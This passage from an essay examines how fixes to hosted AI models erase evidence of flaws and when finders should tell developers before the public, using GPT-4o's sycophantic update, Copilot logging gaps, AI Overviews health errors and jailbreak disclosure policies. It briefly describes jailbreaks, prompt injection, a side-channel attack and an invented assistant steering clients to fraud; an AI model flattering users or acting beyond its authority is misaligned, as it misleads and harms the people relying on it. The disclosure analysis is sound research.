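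Two of the hosts show that more disclosure is feasible. Together AI publishes the numerical precision of its models. Replicate identifies each deployment by a content hash, a short code computed from the files that changes if the files change. It also keeps old versions available, so an evaluator who records the hash can later request exactly the same files. Evaluators still have to trust the host to be honest about what it runs, since it computes the hash and operates the servers. Secure hardware of the kind that Cai and colleagues tested could reduce the need for that trust.

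The gap between chat apps and APIs is harder for outsiders to work around. Most of the patients in the tester's case would use the app, but only the API lets the tester pin a version. API results are more repeatable, but the system tested may differ from the one patients use. Testing both would be better, recording the date for app results and the snapshot for API results. Of the seven companies with chat apps, only Mistral includes changes to its app in the release notes for developers.

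A tester may also breach a contract by running the trials. Cohere scored highly for transparency, but its terms forbid using its service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict competing uses in terms that could also cover benchmarking. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and benchmarking was among its concerns, according to press reports. Developers are much less likely to act against a medical researcher than against a rival company, but they still could. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking in the public interest.

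### GPT-4o and its missing snapshot

The flattering version of GPT-4o from April 2025 would be an obvious candidate for independent study. By then OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in ChatGPT, all under the name GPT-4o. The April update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that limited flattery.

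OpenAI had tested the update before launch. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to go ahead. After the rollback, it promised to announce even subtle updates. Consistent with that promise, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant in its release notes on 28 May 2026, although the model kept its name in both ChatGPT and the API.

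Outsiders cannot test OpenAI's explanation of the April failure on the model itself, because there is no public snapshot on which to reproduce the flattery, one of the best-known behavioural flaws in any chatbot. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), OpenAI made the current ChatGPT version of GPT-4o available in March 2025 under the alias chatgpt-4o-latest and said it planned to bring the improvements to a dated model. By August 2026 it had not issued one. The last dated snapshot is from November 2024, five months before the flattery episode.

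OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4o in stages. It removed the model from ChatGPT when GPT-5 launched in August 2025, then restored it after users protested. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. The alias chatgpt-4o-latest closed four days later. Batista (2026) confirmed in *Fim de uma era* that OpenAI shut down older GPT-4 models in the API in October as planned. OpenAI will close the two remaining dated GPT-4o snapshots on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice, although its policy promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require faster removal.

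These retirements also affect studies that use a model as a tool. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort 61,846 posts from the campaign to save GPT-4o into categories. OpenAI will retire GPT-4o mini on the same day in January, after which other researchers will be unable to repeat the sorting with the same model.

### How long snapshots last

Other recent snapshots have lasted little more than a year. The August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 closes on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 exactly a year after the date in its name. Models can be withdrawn from the apps even sooner. In *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, Blake (2026) reported in November that OpenAI would withdraw GPT-5.6, which it launched in July, from ChatGPT.

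Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. If a researcher agrees to stay silent for three months while Anthropic works on a fix, Anthropic could announce and complete the snapshot's retirement within that time. Researchers can look up retirement dates for both OpenAI and Anthropic models in advance, and OpenAI's API can return the date automatically. They should check the date before agreeing to any delay.

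Another host may keep a model available after its developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while AWS Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere's command-r-03-2024 stayed on Bedrock for eleven months after Cohere withdrew it from its own service. The extra months are useful for repeating an experiment, but a different result would be hard to interpret because the second host may use different filters or precision.

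### Keeping the weights without opening access

Developers can keep a model's weights after retiring it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason it gave was that retiring models restricts research on them.

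A model whose weights are preserved could be tested later. But if nobody can query it, it is about as useful to an outsider as a deleted one. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed the commitment but saw much more to do, especially in finding practical ways to preserve access. Recreating many past answers would also require the old system prompt, classifiers and retrieval settings, which Anthropic's commitment does not mention keeping.

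*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes an October proposal by GPT-4o's supporters that OpenAI publish the retired model's weights as an archive, without its training data or internal tools. Researchers would no longer need OpenAI's permission to use the model. But anyone could run the weights without the safeguards that surrounded GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so the archive would reproduce the model more faithfully than the product.

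### Should flawed versions stay available?

Developers have good reasons not to keep every old version on general sale. Anthropic explains that the cost and complexity of public access grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. Old models can also be harmful. Wu notes that OpenAI presented GPT-5 as an improvement on GPT-4o partly because it reduced unhealthy emotional reliance. Leaving GPT-4o in the app would expose more people to that risk. In the dosing case, it would be indefensible to keep the flawed chatbot available to patients so that researchers could study it.

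Both reasons are weaker against restricted research access. A researcher who sends 200 invented dosing questions will not follow the advice. The developer could verify applicants' identities, limit the number of requests and log their use. A model with a universal jailbreak that could help someone build a weapon would justify more caution, and perhaps only a few vetted evaluators should have access to it.

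The cost is harder to judge from outside. In the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, one person suggested restarting old models from time to time. Another expected this to cost nearly as much as running them continuously. The first replied that most of the expense probably came from serving millions of users, though keeping old software working might add to it. Neither had figures. OpenAI tells developers that they may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown, so a customer who will pay can at least sometimes keep using a model, though few independent researchers could probably afford to.

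Anthropic has tried a cheaper form of access with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still use the model in the app, and others can apply for API access. Anthropic intends to approve applications liberally but has not promised similar access to other models. It chose Opus 3 partly because many users and researchers were fond of it. Under this arrangement the developer decides whom to admit, and it would have less reason to welcome applicants who wanted to study a model it had withdrawn for giving dangerous advice.

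## How a fix can erase the evidence of a flaw

Once a developer has fixed a flaw, outsiders usually have to rely on records from before the fix. They may need to prove that the flaw existed, how often it appeared, how long it lasted, or what the developer knew, and a patch can ruin the evidence for one of these while barely affecting the evidence for another.

### Existence, frequency, duration and knowledge

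The easiest way to show that a flaw exists is to let a doubter type the question and read the answer. In May 2024, people were sharing screenshots of absurd answers from AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. Google warned in a blog post, *AI Overviews*, that many of the screenshots were fake and encouraged readers to run the searches themselves. This check works only while the system stays the same, because after a fix a genuine screenshot fails it just as a fake one does. The dosing tester would still have the saved answers, and if the developer logged the same conversations, its records could show whether those answers are authentic.

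Saved answers also preserve how often the flaw appeared, but only for the trials run before the fix. If the tester had stopped at 20 trials with three bad answers, the observed rate would still be 15 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 5 to 36 percent, and after a fix nobody could run more trials to narrow that range. Estimating how often real patients get dangerous advice would require the developer's logs, since only the developer sees what patients ask. Users can save their own chats, but the chats that people happened to save would be a poor basis for a rate. Menczer (2026) therefore slightly overstates the problem in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* by arguing that when AI guidance causes harm, no record exists outside the platform.

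A fix that somebody notices shows when the flaw ended, but not when it began. The tester's first bad answer shows only that the flaw was there by that day. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the traces that AI systems leave behind, lists the records that can date a behaviour's first appearance: test and audit results, user feedback, backups and version histories. Companies usually keep most of these private, but user feedback is often public. A dated forum post about a strange dose could show that the flaw was months older than the tester's trials.

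Evidence of what the developer knew survives a fix best because it is in emails, support tickets and test reports rather than in the model's behaviour. A private report adds to this evidence, since a developer that has acknowledged a tester's message can hardly claim that nobody had told it about the flaw. Finding out whether its staff knew earlier requires its internal records. Staeves and colleagues advise investigators to start with ordinary documents like these and often to treat the model as a last resort, because established methods exist for analysing documents but reliable methods for analysing a model do not yet exist. An outsider normally needs the developer's cooperation or a court order to see such documents.

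### What different investigators can reach

Some investigators therefore lose much more evidence than others to the same fix. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) sorts investigators by what they can access. Those with full ("white-box") access have the weights, the training data and the records of how the model was built, and they usually work for the developer. Those with partial ("grey-box") access, typically companies that build products on another company's model, have logs, system prompts and retrieval databases but not the model. Outside ("black-box") investigators, such as most regulators and the dosing tester, see only the model's inputs and outputs.

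Their running example is an invented financial assistant that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The developer traces the behaviour to corrupted training examples with high confidence. The financial firm compares its logs, prompts and retrieved documents and can rule out a corrupted document as the sole cause, but its confidence is medium because it cannot look inside the model. The regulator has transcripts and a version name, and then learns that the developer has already updated the model. It can show that the assistant behaved badly but not why, so its confidence is low. Because the case is invented, these ratings only illustrate the argument.

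Dehghantanha and Homayoun also rank evidence by how quickly it disappears. The contents of processor memory may last less than one request. The full text the model received, including the system prompt and any retrieved passages, usually disappears with the request unless someone logged it. Server logs and retrieval databases last longer, and weights and training data last longest. This evidence can be hard for outsiders to obtain, because the short-lived kinds survive only if someone set up logging in advance and the developer keeps the durable kinds.

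Suppose the developer fixes the dosing chatbot by editing its system prompt. The weights are unchanged, but without the old prompt they will not reliably reproduce the 30 bad answers. A pharmacy chain that had built its own assistant on the same model could have kept its prompts and logs, which would still show what its customers saw. The tester has only the answers and perhaps a version name. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want developers to provide "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that links an answer to the exact model, settings and retrieved material used to produce it. They describe this capability as missing, and nobody has yet tried their proposed procedure across a range of real investigations.

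### Testing the chatbot after the fix

Suppose the tester sends the developer all 200 questions and learns two weeks later that a fix is live. The tester reruns the original questions and then tries 200 reworded ones. For example, a question about ibuprofen for a 12-kilogram toddler becomes one about how many spoonfuls to give "my little one", who weighs about 26 pounds.

| Questions | Before the report | After the fix |
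|---|---|---|
| The 200 reported questions | 30 bad answers (15%) | 0 bad answers |
| 200 reworded questions | Not tested | 18 bad answers (9%) |

The original count of 30 gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 11 to 21 percent for the failure rate. Over many studies, about 95 in 100 such intervals contain the true rate. Bad luck is not a credible explanation for the gap between this result and a true rate of only 2 or 3 percent, so anyone who claims the chatbot failed that rarely on questions like these has to challenge how the tester ran the trials.

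A system that shows no failures after a fix may still fail occasionally. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 200 safe answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^200, which is 5 percent when *p* is about 1.5 percent. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is now no higher than that. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same limit. At the old rate of 15 percent, 200 safe answers in a row would be less likely than one in a trillion, so the system's behaviour on these questions has certainly changed.

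After the fix, 18 of the reworded questions still fail, while none of the reported questions do. That is a failure rate of 9 percent for the reworded questions, with an interval of about 6 to 14 percent. If the fix had made both sets equally safe, the chance of all 18 failures falling among the reworded questions would be about 1 in 400,000. The developer has probably fixed the reported examples without fixing the underlying flaw. A classifier tuned to the report's wording could produce this pattern, and so could retraining on the reported questions.

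The tester can't say how much the fix helped on the reworded questions, because the table has no failure rate for them before the fix. If the model had failed on them 30 percent of the time, the fix removed most of the danger even on these questions, but if it had failed 9 percent of the time, the fix did nothing for them. Comparing 9 percent with the original 15 percent does not help much, because the wording differs and a gap of that size would arise by chance about 6 or 7 times in 100. The tester could have measured the missing rate by running the reworded questions before reporting the flaw and leaving them out of the report, but the fix has made that impossible.

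### What a sceptic could still say

A sceptic could question whether a saved answer is authentic, since anyone can edit a screenshot and a text file is even easier to change. In its 2024 post, Google said that supposed overviews about smoking in pregnancy and leaving dogs in hot cars were fakes that had never appeared. Genuine screenshots can also mislead. In Patient Information Forum's *The Eve Appeal shares concerns over Google AI search summaries*, a cancer charity describes getting a different summary each time it repeated the same search. The summary for one of its searches wrongly listed a Pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. A screenshot of that summary would prove that the error occurred, but not that the next person to run the search saw it.

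A more serious objection concerns the choice of prompts. The tester's 15 percent is the failure rate on questions that the tester wrote, and patients may ask different ones. Google complained in 2024 about nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce errors, and noted that practically nobody had asked "How many rocks should I eat?" before the answer went viral. Questions about children's medicine are more ordinary, but the tester still has to explain how he or she chose them. The reworded set is even more open to suspicion, because a tester who tried 1,000 rewordings, found 18 failures and reported only a batch of 200 that contained them all would report a failure rate of 9 percent instead of 1.8 percent.

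The sceptic could also ask whether the 200 trials were independent. If the tester asked 20 questions ten times each, and the model failed three of them every time, the 200 trials would be little better than 20 as evidence about dosing questions in general. Finally, the sceptic could object that the tester decided which answers were dangerous. This objection is the easiest to answer after a fix, because a pharmacist who does not know which set each answer came from can regrade the saved answers.

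Developers' own figures need the same scrutiny. Google reported in 2024 that it had found a policy violation on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that showed an overview. Outsiders cannot check that number, and it counts only answers that broke Google's content policies, so it may have left out errors such as a misleading range for a blood test.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot and the missing log entries

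Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read and summarise a company's files. Each time it opens one, it should add an entry to the company's audit log, which records who accessed what. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, of the security-training company Pistachio, noticed that some entries were missing. His Pistachio article, *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, explains that if a user asked for a summary that didn't link to the file, Copilot added no entry to the log. A dishonest employee could have read confidential files this way without leaving a trace. Entries also went missing by accident, which is how Korman found the flaw.

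Korman reported the flaw immediately. Microsoft marked the report as "reproducing" on 7 July, but when Korman tried to add more evidence on 10 July, Copilot already behaved differently. He worried that Microsoft would now say it could not reproduce the problem, but it classed the flaw as "important" and promised a full fix for 17 August. If Microsoft had disputed the flaw, Korman's position would have been much weaker, because he could no longer collect new examples. Copilot had also truncated his chat history, so he could not show a case where the flaw had occurred by accident.

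Microsoft declined to issue a CVE, saying first that customers had nothing to install and then that the flaw was not "critical". According to heise online's *AI assistant* (2025), Microsoft had promised a year earlier to issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers did not need to act. This flaw was rated "important", which fell below that threshold. On 14 August the company told Korman that it did not plan to inform customers.

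Customers still needed to treat their older logs as incomplete, because the fix changed only what Copilot logged from then on. A company investigating a leak from June 2025 might see no entry for a file and wrongly conclude that nobody had opened it through Copilot. A notice would have warned the company against drawing that conclusion, even if Microsoft could not say which entries were missing.

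The best evidence of how long the flaw lasted came from outside Microsoft. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had described the problem at the Black Hat conference in August 2024. If it was the same flaw throughout, it was at least eleven months old when Korman reported it, and Microsoft had already received a public warning. Nobody outside the company can tell how many log entries were lost in that time.

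### Copilot Studio and the partial repair

A similar flaw in another Microsoft product, the AI agent-building service Copilot Studio, shows why outsiders need to keep testing after a fix. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) describes how the security company Datadog found four kinds of administrative change that left no log entry, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. Someone with editing rights could have removed an agent's login requirement, turned off its conversation logging and published the new version. They could then have extracted the agent's data as an anonymous visitor.

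Datadog reported the flaw to Microsoft on 2 September 2025. Microsoft replicated it within two weeks and repaired the logging by 5 October, and Datadog confirmed on 15 October that all four changes now produced log entries. By 13 November, two of them, removing a login requirement and switching off conversation logs, were no longer being logged reliably. Microsoft prepared another fix for January, after which one of the two was logged some of the time. In March 2026 Microsoft's engineers said they could not replicate the problem, but Knowles reported that it continued.

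Microsoft confirmed the original flaw by replicating it in September. It has not replicated the recurrence, although both sides may be honestly describing what they saw. An intermittent fault can easily appear in one team's tests and not in another's, perhaps because they use different accounts or servers. Knowles says the entries appeared occasionally or not at all. A count, such as 14 missing entries in 20 attempts, would be harder to dismiss, and Microsoft's engineers could use it to estimate how many attempts they need to reproduce the fault.

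The repair in this case also did not last. An outsider who checked only in mid-October would have recorded it as complete. Datadog caught the relapse because it had kept its test procedure and used it again a month later.

### Liver tests in Google's AI Overviews

In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that Google's AI Overviews were giving misleading health advice. The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* explains that the answer to one search, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests", took no account of age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, and that experts feared seriously ill people would think their results were normal and skip follow-up appointments. Google then removed the overviews for that search and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests". Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that both searches now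 returned ordinary search excerpts.

The Independent reported that slightly different searches still produced overviews at the time, including "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" (LFT stands for liver function test). Google said it was reviewing them. It had removed the reported examples without removing overviews from the subject. This resembles the dosing case, but the evidence is weaker because an overview can appear without being misleading, and nobody published failure counts for either set of searches. The British Liver Trust (2026), a patient charity, welcomed the change and warned only that a differently worded question "may still" bring up a misleading answer.

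Google did not concede that the removed answers were wrong. It told The Independent that it does not comment on individual removals, and that its clinicians had found the information in many of the reported cases "not inaccurate" and supported by high-quality websites. Readers would need to see the original answers to judge that defence, but Google no longer showed them.

Health charities had documented the liver search months earlier. Patient Information Forum's *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, a report from May 2025, said that the first summary was accurate only for adult men, and that results could differ from normal UK values by up to a factor of ten because the sources were American and Indian. According to Patient Information Forum's *PIF to call for UK-wide framework for safe AI-generated health information*, the charities presented the report to Google in July 2025.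 These records show that the problem existed on two dates about eight months apart, and that Google had been told of it roughly six months before the removals. They cannot show that the overview was misleading throughout that period, especially since the May report said it was virtually impossible to get the same answer twice.

In another case from the report, the evidence disappeared without any action by Google. An AI Overview had wrongly treated two separate diagnoses of multiple sclerosis as stages of one disease. The MS Society, a British charity, corrected the answer with a web page that addressed the question directly. AI Overviews draw on live web pages, so an outsider can change an answer by changing what the system finds. The charity said it had caught the error only by chance.

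Outsiders still lack a systematic record of such errors. In November 2026, Liver UK (2026), formerly the British Liver Trust, joined other charities in asking the British government for safety standards and proper monitoring of how AI-generated health information affects patients.

### Why developers fix the examples first

A narrow fix can be the right first step. After Google's change, people who typed the two reported searches no longer saw the disputed ranges, and some of them may have had liver disease. Engineers can reproduce and test the prompts in a report, whereas the wider flaw may take weeks to understand. Google said in 2024 that it looks for updates that improve broad groups of queries rather than simply fixing them one by one. The January removals look narrower than that, but they may have given Google time for a broader repair.

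Microsoft also had reason to fix the Copilot flaw before Korman finished collecting evidence, since dishonest employees could have kept using it to read files unrecorded. None of these cases offers good evidence that a company made a fix to hide something, and Microsoft confirmed both logging flaws to the people who reported them. Its decision not to tell Copilot customers is much harder to defend, because the fix was due to be in place by 18 August and a notice then would have given attackers little to use.

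Most of the damage to evidence is probably a side effect of ordinary maintenance. Developers also have reasons not to keep everything, since chat logs contain personal information and, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge, some of the most useful evidence may include trade secrets. But the records a quick fix overwrites are often small. An old system prompt is about a page of text, and a classifier's previous settings may fit in one file. A developer could save dated copies of both before changing them and still protect patients the same day.

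## Should the developer be told before the public?

A developer that keeps dated copies of its prompts and classifier settings makes a private report much less costly to the person who sends it. The tester with the 30 dangerous dosing answers cannot count on that, and has to decide whom to tell anyway. The standard advice from software security is to tell the developer first. The argument for it has four premises:

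1. The developer can fix the flaw.
2. The developer will fix it if told.
3. Publishing before the fix would help attackers more than users.
4. Waiting costs little.

The conclusion is that the finder should tell the developer and stay silent until there is a fix. Premises 1 and 2 support telling the developer, while premises 3 and 4 support telling nobody else in the meantime. A finder can accept the first piece of advice and reject the second, for instance by writing to the developer in the morning and publishing in the afternoon.

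### What a developer can fix

For installed software, the first premise is usually true. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) observe in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch fully removes the flaw, and that automatic updates deliver it. Many people put off updating, as Claude Code's customers did, but they still have the option, and the patch protects everyone who installs it.

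Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that this would carry over to AI. In 2019 OpenAI had held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse, calling its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Critics used arguments from software security to call for publishing everything. Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers were borrowing these ideas too freely. They expected the vulnerabilities that AI exploits to be harder to patch, on average, than software vulnerabilities, because AI misuse so often relies on people's habits. In one case, criminals exploited people's trust in a familiar voice by using synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. A company can't remove that trust with a software update.

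This is a good argument about what people can do with AI, but it applies less well to flaws in a hosted model. Shevlane and Dafoe themselves distinguish between whether an effective solution exists and how hard it is to spread. Central servers make a solution much easier to spread, and the paper gives the example of a website, where a fix takes effect immediately. Similarly, users didn't have to do anything when OpenAI made an emergency edit to GPT-4o's system prompt.

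Whether a solution exists at all depends on whether the weakness is, in their phrase, "baked into the fundamentals of the system". A developer may be able to block a particular jailbreak in days without knowing how to make the model resist every other one, so two claims that seem to conflict can both be true. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak. According to Google's rules for bug hunters, quoted by Piao, Li and Woods (2025) in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". The first premise therefore holds for many specific flaws but often fails for the general weakness behind them, so a finder should work out which of the two they have found.

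### Whether the developer will act

Software vendors used to ignore many private reports. Coordinated disclosure gives them a reason to hurry, because the finder will eventually publish whether or not the flaw is fixed.

AI companies' written policies on vulnerability reports are mixed. Piao and colleagues examined 264 companies that sell products with substantial AI capabilities and found that 36 percent had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Another 40 percent paid for valid reports, 16 percent accepted reports without paying, and the rest offered little more than an email address. Only 18 percent mentioned AI problems in their policies. Among companies that supply models, only 8 percent lacked a channel and 48 percent mentioned AI problems.

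The policies that do mention AI often exclude the flaws most specific to it. The table shows how many times they put some common types of flaw in or out of scope. Prompt injection means planting instructions in material a model will read, and hallucination means stating invented facts.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Extracting a copy of the model | 9 | 1 |
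| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The tester's report would probably fall under harmful output or hallucination. Eight vendors justified exclusions by citing a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven said the behaviour was expected from such a model. Five excluded problems that nobody could reproduce reliably, a concern that a count of 30 bad answers in 200 trials addresses fairly well. OpenAI's reason was that some problems "cannot be fixed directly".

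A company that excludes a flaw from its bounty may still repair it. Google, for example, directs reports of abuse risks to a separate programme. Piao and colleagues class 46 vendors as proactive because they say how to report AI problems, even if some of those problems earn no reward. Another 115 don't mention AI, and 103 either reject AI reports or have no reporting channel. A tester who contacts a vendor in the last group has little reason to expect a prompt repair.

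*Whisper Leak* (2025) shows how developers responded in practice when many of them received the same report. The paper describes a side-channel attack on language models, which infers private information from by-products such as the size and timing of network traffic. In June 2025 the researchers notified 28 providers and gave demonstrations to those that asked. OpenAI and xAI dealt with the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to fix it, for various reasons, and several never answered despite repeated reminders. The researchers published in November.

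That is a poor response to a security vulnerability with a technical fix, the kind of flaw that disclosure programmes handle best. However, the four companies named serve a very large number of people. It is better to ask whether the second premise is true of a particular developer than to assume it is true of AI companies in general.

### Evidence that publicity helps

The threat of publication is useful only if publicity makes companies act. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang compiled data on how quickly vendors patched installed software, and concluded in a 2010 paper that disclosure speeds up patching. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyzed their data on flaws from 2001 to 2003 and found that vendors took longer to patch the publicly disclosed flaws than the privately reported ones. The likely explanation is that finders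 tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fixed those first, which makes the effect of disclosure hard to measure.

The blogger then used a regression to control for severity and concluded that private reporting delayed patches by about 35 percent on average, with estimated delays of around 90 percent for minor flaws and 13 percent for severe ones. These figures deserve little weight, because the blogger calls the quality of the regression model very poor, and an improved version put the average delay at 63 percent. Even the direction of the effect is doubtful, since the positive coefficient reported for private disclosure would ordinarily mean, in this type of regression, that patches arrived sooner. Publicity may plausibly matter most for flaws a vendor would otherwise neglect, but this analysis cannot establish that.

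A study of face-analysis products offers more direct evidence about AI. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial services that classified a person's gender from a photograph, and found that all three made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. On 19 December they sent Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the maker of Face++, each only its own results. About seven weeks later they published the results with the companies' names.

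*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest group error rates.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
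| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |

All three named companies released new versions within about seven months of the private notice, and their error rates on darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, did much worse. Public naming probably contributed to the difference, especially since each company could see its competitors' results.

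The comparison is weaker than it looks, though. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as much from a worse starting point. The auditors also chose the companies deliberately, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Most importantly, the companies received both private notice and publicity. IBM had already shared improved results by the time the first study appeared, so private notice alone may have prompted its work. The study supports telling companies and then publishing, but it can't show that publishing without notice would have worked as well.

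The re-audit also gives a reason to test again after a company announces a fix. Using its own version of the test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 percent on darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97 percent. IBM had counted only the answers in which its system was at least 99 percent confident, whereas the auditors counted every answer. Both figures could be accurate, but a customer who read only IBM's would have had far too favourable an impression of the system.

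### Who gains from early publication

The third premise is strongest when a flaw gives attackers something to exploit and users have no way to protect themselves. If a researcher publishes a working attack on a word processor before there is a patch, criminals can use it at once, while most users can only stop opening documents. The usual objection is that attackers may already know about the flaw, in which case secrecy withholds it only from the people at risk.

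A finder can try to estimate how much publication would help attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that it helps them to the extent that they can apply the knowledge but would not have discovered it themselves. It helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" most, because they have enough skill to use the method but not enough to invent it. For a jailbreak, that zone may be very wide, since anyone can paste in a prompt. Finding a jailbreak can take more skill, though perhaps not much time. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, mentions a jailbreak of a frontier model that took six hours of expert effort. Publishing that jailbreak would help many less capable people a lot, but it would do little for a determined group with its own expert.

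Shevlane and Dafoe advise finders to make the decision they would want the whole field to make, and to disregard the common argument that somebody else will publish soon anyway. This seems right as a check on rationalisation, because if every finder accepted that argument, none would keep a dangerous method private. But finders should still consider what attackers already know, because that changes how much harm publication would do.

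Some flaws have no simple fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. Building owners had no simple remedy short of replacing the whole system of locks, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. The researcher came from computer security and was used to publishing flaws so that people could repair them. Publication gave burglars a method long before most owners could change their locks, but it also let owners decide whether to take that risk.

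Most behavioural flaws involve no attacker whom disclosure could help. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose, for example, injures people who are using it as intended. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss unintended harms of this kind in an appendix, and note that the main remedy is to fix the technology itself. Warning the public about such flaws has an obvious benefit and little security risk. A malicious person might deliberately send a victim to a chatbot with a known fault, but that seems far-fetched compared with the risk to ordinary patients.

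### What waiting costs, and what telling costs

Delaying disclosure of a flaw in installed software mostly exposes users to attackers who have found the same flaw. If there are no such attackers, waiting a few weeks may do almost no harm. A behavioural flaw, however, does harm every day it remains. A chatbot that gives bad dosing advice harms its users while the finder stays silent, whether or not anyone else knows about the flaw.

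The four premises also leave out the downside of telling the developer. In software security, this used to be mainly the risk of a lawsuit. With a hosted model, a report also lets the developer change the only copy of the evidence. A finder can limit the loss of evidence by finishing the measurements before reporting, as in *Whisper Leak*, whose published results all date from before the providers' fixes. But as the dosing example showed, the finder may not know until after the fix which further measurements would have been useful.

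Those who favor telling the developer first can reply that a researcher who leaves a flaw unreported in order to study it is experimenting on users without their consent. If the developer can repair a serious fault this week, losing some evidence is usually acceptable. This is a convincing reason not to delay the report, but it does not justify keeping the public uninformed, nor does it excuse a developer that could easily have saved the old settings and failed to.

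Legal risk can also deter a finder from telling the developer, and safe harbour is the usual remedy. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses in 67 percent of the policies that mention AI but only 18 percent of those that don't. Safe harbour reduces the finder's legal risk in reporting privately, but it doesn't require the developer to fix the flaw.

### Transluce's policy as a worked example

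Transluce has turned considerations like these into a short disclosure policy, the first version of which is dated 27 August 2026. Its stated aims are to reduce harm by warning developers early where that is likely to help, and to keep Transluce free to publish and to hold developers accountable. Transluce designed the policy to satisfy AEF-1, a standard that requires independent evaluators to publish and follow a disclosure policy.

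Transluce generally tells the affected developer about a security vulnerability before telling the public. If the system is publicly available, Transluce usually won't delay public disclosure for more than 60 days unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is working in good faith on a fix. If the vulnerability might affect other systems, Transluce may also tell the developers of those systems and the companies that host them.

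For behavioural flaws, Transluce decides case by case whether to give notice before it publishes. It considers three factors:

- whether a reasonable and specific fix exists and is feasible, or whether the flaw is an unsolved scientific problem
- whether the developer is likely to fix the flaw within a reasonable period of notice
- whether keeping the flaw private during that period would help or harm public safety

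These factors correspond closely to the first three premises. The third factor also covers part of the fourth premise, because Transluce asks whether public knowledge would help consumers choose safer products without giving malicious actors much help. Security vulnerabilities don't require the same questions, because Transluce already defines them as flaws that have a feasible fix and that a malicious actor could use to do concrete harm.

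That makes the policy consistent but leaves some of the difficulty in the definitions. If a universal jailbreak turned out to have no feasible fix, for example, it would no longer meet the definition of a security vulnerability, and Transluce would presumably have to treat it as a behavioural flaw. A finder who follows the policy should therefore ask whether a fix is feasible before choosing the category.

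There are five exceptions. First, Transluce may withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as details that would help someone produce a chemical or biological weapon, and may give the developer more detail than it gives the public. This is especially relevant to open-weight models. Second, it may withhold some attack prompts so it can later check whether the developer has fixed the broader problem or only made a narrow repair like the one in the dosing example.

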